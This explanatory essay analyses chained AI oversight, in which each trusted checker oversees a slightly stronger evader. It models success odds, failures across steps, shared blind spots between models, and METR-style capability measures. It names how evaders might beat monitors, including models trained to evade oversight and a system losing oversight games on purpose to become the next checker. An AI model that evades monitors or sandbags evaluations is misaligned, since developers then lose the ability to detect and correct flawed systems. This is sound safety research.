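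Small steps can help even when the overseer starts with no advantage, if its rating rises faster with general ability than the evader's. Suppose the two start level, but each point of general ability adds a full point to the overseer's rating and half a point to the evader's. One step across 800 points succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 12% of the time, because the overseer's rating rises more than the evader's between the first step and the second. If the evader gains the full point and the overseer the half point, success falls from 1% with one step to 0.3% with two. Small steps therefore help only where the task favours the overseer, either from the start or increasingly as both sides become more capable.

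When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the capability gap, or four to five steps for a gap of 800 points. For the 800-point chain to succeed 99% of the time, the overseer would need an edge of about 1,240 points, large enough that it would lose to an equally capable evader only about once in 1,260 games.

Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks that favour the overseer and where overseers improve faster than evaders. Developers could also try to give the overseer an advantage, such as more time, several assistants or access to the other system's internal activations. If they can't, dividing the gap into smaller steps won't help.

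### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, connections between steps could make errors build up or partly cancel out.

In the four-step chain with a 400-point edge, each check succeeds 76% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four succeed 33% of the time. But if they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all use the same testing method, the chain succeeds 76% of the time. Dependence can therefore make a chain safer than the formula predicts, but it can also make the chain more dangerous, for instance if an evader that gets past one check can weaken the next.

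The evaders in these games were also only prompted, which limited how well they played. In the wargame, most models used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. Models trained to evade oversight might find better strategies, and success rates that look flat in these tests could begin to rise with capability. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models this way but couldn't, because outsiders could not modify many of them.

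### Whether passing a check makes a system trustworthy

In the chain, the untrusted evader in one step becomes the trusted overseer in the next. The formula counts a check as a success if the overseer wins the game. But if the overseer wins by catching a fault, the developers have learned that they shouldn't trust the new system, and they still need another system to be the overseer in the next step.

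Developers who catch a flawed system would presumably correct it or train a replacement, and the model leaves this out. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of flawed systems, and the developers train a replacement after each catch. If every replacement is also flawed, one will eventually get through, on average at the tenth attempt. Repeated attempts are safe only if training usually removes the underlying problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that ineffective corrections may allow failures to persist from one system to its successors.

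A system can also change after it passes a safety check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any safety certificate applies only to the system as it was when someone checked it. After a change, someone has to check the system again, and it may act before they finish. The paper concludes that a series of certificates, one for each stage, never guarantees that the system will stay safe. It applies the same reasoning to layers of AI supervisors, including those in amplification and debate.

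This argument counts against a guarantee that covers every possible system, but it doesn't rule out good evidence about a particular one. Developers can also keep a new model away from real work until they have tested it. The argument is more worrying for systems that keep learning while people use them, because those systems can change without being tested first.

### Errors that models share

A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. A standard measure of similarity asks how far they exceed this:

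similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. A model that relied on its own answers to check the other's would then miss 55% of the other's mistakes, compared with 10% if the mistakes were independent.

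*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a refined version of this measure that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. The researchers sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggests that using a different type of neural network may not be enough to remove it.

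They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

The study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to mistakes in long pieces of work. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. But if the trend continues, a chain would lose some of its protection as it reached more capable systems, because the checkers and the systems they check would share more blind spots.

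Small steps may make a checker less likely to notice the stronger system's mistakes, because a system only slightly stronger than its checker will often come from the same developer and have much the same training. The researchers compared models from different developers to keep such links from distorting the results, and models from one developer may be more alike than the ones they compared.

A later, more capable checker in a chain has a real chance of finding what an earlier one missed if the checkers have different blind spots. If they all share a blind spot, a flaw that passes the first check because of it will pass the others too, and a long record of successful checks may give the developers false confidence.

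*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) likewise argues that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they monitor, and that several supervisors may fail together. It recommends using different kinds of evidence and separating the supervisors' authority, not just adding more layers. For example, a developer could combine a checker from another company with automatic tests and human review. The paper makes a design argument and does not measure how much such variety would help.

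### How large a step is

To take small steps, developers need to know how much stronger the next system is. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't.

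By early 2026, the strongest models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Even if the 6-hour figure for GPT-5.2 was exact, the step between the two models could have been anything from a slight decrease to an elevenfold increase. A developer who wanted to limit each step to a factor of 1.5 couldn't have told whether this one was small enough.

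METR updated its tests on November 20, 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and by a factor of 1.5 in about nine weeks. To keep each step to a factor of 1.5 or less, developers would have to finish checking each system within nine weeks or slow down work on its successor.

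The new tests have not removed the difficulty. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the time horizon compares models with people, and timing people on long tasks is slow. Timing one person on one of the 24-month projects in Clymer's plan would take two years. Some of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

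### Why one number is not enough

A single measure of ability can hide the differences that matter for oversight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

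Much of a checker's work in a chain is designing tests and judging arguments. Models have improved quickly at writing code, which is more useful to the evader in a game like the code game. If a new generation improves more at coding than at judgement, the gap in such a game can widen even though the step in general ability is no larger than the last one. The gap may narrow in games where the evader also needs judgement, for example to predict what the overseer will notice.

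Other measures suggest slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, so they exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work. It reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. If that is right, developers may have more time to check each system. But checking is often not clear-cut either, so the AI systems used for it could also improve slowly.

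METR's second measure, the expenditure horizon, is the amount of spending below which an AI system can achieve the same improvement more cheaply than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

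These gains look small compared with the growth in time horizons, and there is no obvious way to convert either measure into an Elo rating for overseeing or evading. A developer who kept the steps small on one measure could still take a large step on the other. The size of a step may also depend on how much money or computing power the new system can use once deployed.

### Whether developers can keep the steps small

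Developers can save copies of a model during training and test each one against the copy before it, so they can make the steps as small as they like. But the worked example shows that too many steps are also risky if each check has a fixed chance of failing. Frequent checks also take time, and competitors who skip them would get ahead.

AI systems may make this pressure worse by speeding up their own development. Newsroom America reports that METR claimed, in a heavily redacted November 2026 study, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If development speeds up but careful checking doesn't, AI systems will have advanced further by the time checkers finish examining each one.

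Developers could avoid some of the problems of measuring general ability by testing the oversight game itself. Before each step, they would tell the new system to evade the current checker and record how often the checker wins. This directly measures the chance of success in the formula, with no assumptions about slopes. If the checker wins 300 games in a row, the developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. For the five-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each check could fail only about once in 500 games, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 1,500 wins in a row.

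The result is useful only if the games resemble the new system's real work and the system plays as well as it can. A system that wanted to become the next checker would have a reason to lose on purpose.
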